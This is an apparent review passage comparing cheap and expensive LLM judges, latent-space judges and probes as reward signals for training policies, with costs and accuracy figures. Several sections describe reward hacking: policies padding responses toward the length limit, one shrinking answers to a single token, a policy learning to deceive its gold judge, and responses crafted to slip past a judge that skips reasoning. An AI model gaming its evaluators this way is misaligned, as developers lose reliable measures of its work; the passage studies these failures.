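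*RubricEM* (2026) trains research agents whose records of searches and reasoning can be very long. The judge scores every stage of a record in one call, which the paper estimates makes judging 60 to 70% cheaper than the separate calls in *DR Tulu*. This estimate is based on token counts and doesn't show whether the combined scores are easier to exploit. For example, a judge that scores one stage highly could become more lenient when scoring the others.

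*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about accuracy. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked fixed medical responses with little reasoning and up to three criteria per call, 95.5% of its verdicts matched those it gave with more reasoning and one criterion per call.

They also trained policies using several inexpensive verifiers that each checked three criteria per call. Three frontier models from different developers graded the results. With Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the verifier, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on a mix of medical questions rose from 0.33 before training to 0.45. With Grok 4.20, a much more expensive verifier, the score was 0.46.

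But Plesner and colleagues didn't specifically test for reward hacking. In their legal and financial runs, the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. The added length could be useful detail, or it could be the kind of padding that other rubric-trained policies learned. Some inexpensive verifiers also failed outright. With Qwen3-8B as the verifier, the same medical policy's score fell to 0.11, even though Qwen3-8B agreed with the frontier models on 76% of criteria. With another weak verifier, a smaller policy's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one token.

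### Reasoning without writing it out

A judge can also carry out its intermediate steps in internal states instead of text. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LatentGRM, a pairwise judge that works this way.

They took written assessments of responses against rubrics and split each into chunks averaging eight tokens, ending chunks where a criterion, sentence or clause ended if possible. One model learned to compress the assessment into a series of vectors, one per chunk. Another had to reconstruct the rest of the assessment and the verdict from the vectors so far, so the vectors had to retain the important content. The judge then learned to produce such vectors itself, feeding each one back in as input, before choosing response A or B.

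The 8-billion-parameter version of LatentGRM needed about 64 to 79 steps per judgment, while a text-writing judge trained on the same data wrote 582 to 721 tokens. With five votes, this made LatentGRM 6.1 to 7.0 times as fast, so it could compare all 28 pairs in a group of eight in about the time the text-writing judge needs for four or five pairs. Average accuracy over eight sets of comparisons was 69.0% for LatentGRM and 68.1% for the text-writing judge.

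The vectors do affect the verdict. Yuan, Liang and colleagues changed one criterion to favour a particular response, then inserted the resulting vectors into a judgment that used the original rubric. The judge's preference still shifted towards that response, but less than when the judge also saw the changed criterion.

The LatentGRM paper tests speed and accuracy on fixed pairs but doesn't train a policy with the judge, so its resistance to exploitation is unknown. Exploits could also be harder to find because the judge reasons in vectors instead of text. A separate model can turn the vectors back into text, and in a test it recovered almost all the "met" and "not met" decisions. However, those vectors came from existing written assessments, not from the judge's own reasoning about a new response.

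### Probes in place of written verdicts

A probe takes even less compute because the underlying model only has to read the response. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for the GPT-4o labels used to train their probe, which they could then reuse without further labelling.

Unlike LatentGRM, this probe was used as the reward to train a policy, and it led to a higher final score than the answer-only generative judge did. In 100 blind comparisons, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's 72 times. These results show that the policy improved, but not how long the probe would remain reliable if training continued.

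Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested probes that read an agent's internal states. They gave the agent a history that contained a mistake, followed by a step that either continued the mistake or corrected it. Probes on the model's token representations ranked the correct steps no better than chance, and sometimes worse. The probes seemed to measure whether a step fitted the history rather than whether it was right. Using such a probe as a reward could therefore train an agent to persist in its errors.

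Probes on attention, which controls how much the model draws on each earlier token, did much better on these cases but worse when the history was correct. *PAIR* combines the two. These were fixed tests with planted mistakes, and a probe on a separate judge model, like the one Xie and colleagues used, might behave differently.

### A larger judge for the same compute

Instead of paying for reasoning, a developer could run a larger answer-only judge. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* gives a standard estimate of the arithmetic a model with N parameters needs:

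operations = 2N × (tokens read + tokens written)

If the instructions, prompt and response add up to 1,000 tokens, the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments would need roughly this much arithmetic per verdict:

| Judge | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning | 982 | 16 trillion |
| 8B, reasoning | 982 | 32 trillion |
| 14B, answer-only | 1 | 28 trillion |

By this measure, a reasoning judge uses about as much compute as an answer-only judge twice its size. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to higher gold scores than the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge while using little more than half the arithmetic. This is the closest evidence on whether reasoning judges do better at equal compute. It favours reasoning, but the scores come from a gold judge that the policy learned to deceive.

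Two judges that do the same amount of arithmetic can also take different amounts of GPU time. Writing 982 tokens one after another uses a GPU much less efficiently than reading 1,000 at once, so an answer-only judge that took as much GPU time as the reasoning judge might have well over 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues didn't train policies with an answer-only judge that large.

By contrast, in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, answer-only judges usually beat reasoning judges of the same size while using less compute. Even if the gold judge's scores overstated that lead, the extra compute for reasoning produced no measurable improvement.

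On fixed responses, the value of extra reasoning depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof. This raised the cost of grading 200 proofs from $7.07 to $28.61, but agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%. For gpt-oss-120b, more reasoning raised agreement from 72% to 84%.

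*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares the same judges with and without reasoning and finds that reasoning has less room to improve larger models, which are already more accurate without it. The paper proposes deciding for each comparison whether the judge should reason, since reasoning is wasted when it wouldn't change the verdict. In training, though, a policy might learn to write responses that are sent to the judge without reasoning and fool it.

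A developer can also use a cheaper judge for training and a more expensive one for periodic checks. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading the 96,000 responses in one of their medical runs would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 checking one criterion per call, and about $43 with Gemma 4 26B. If Gemma graded all the training responses and Opus graded 1,000 responses at each of ten checkpoints, the grading would cost about $1,375 in total.
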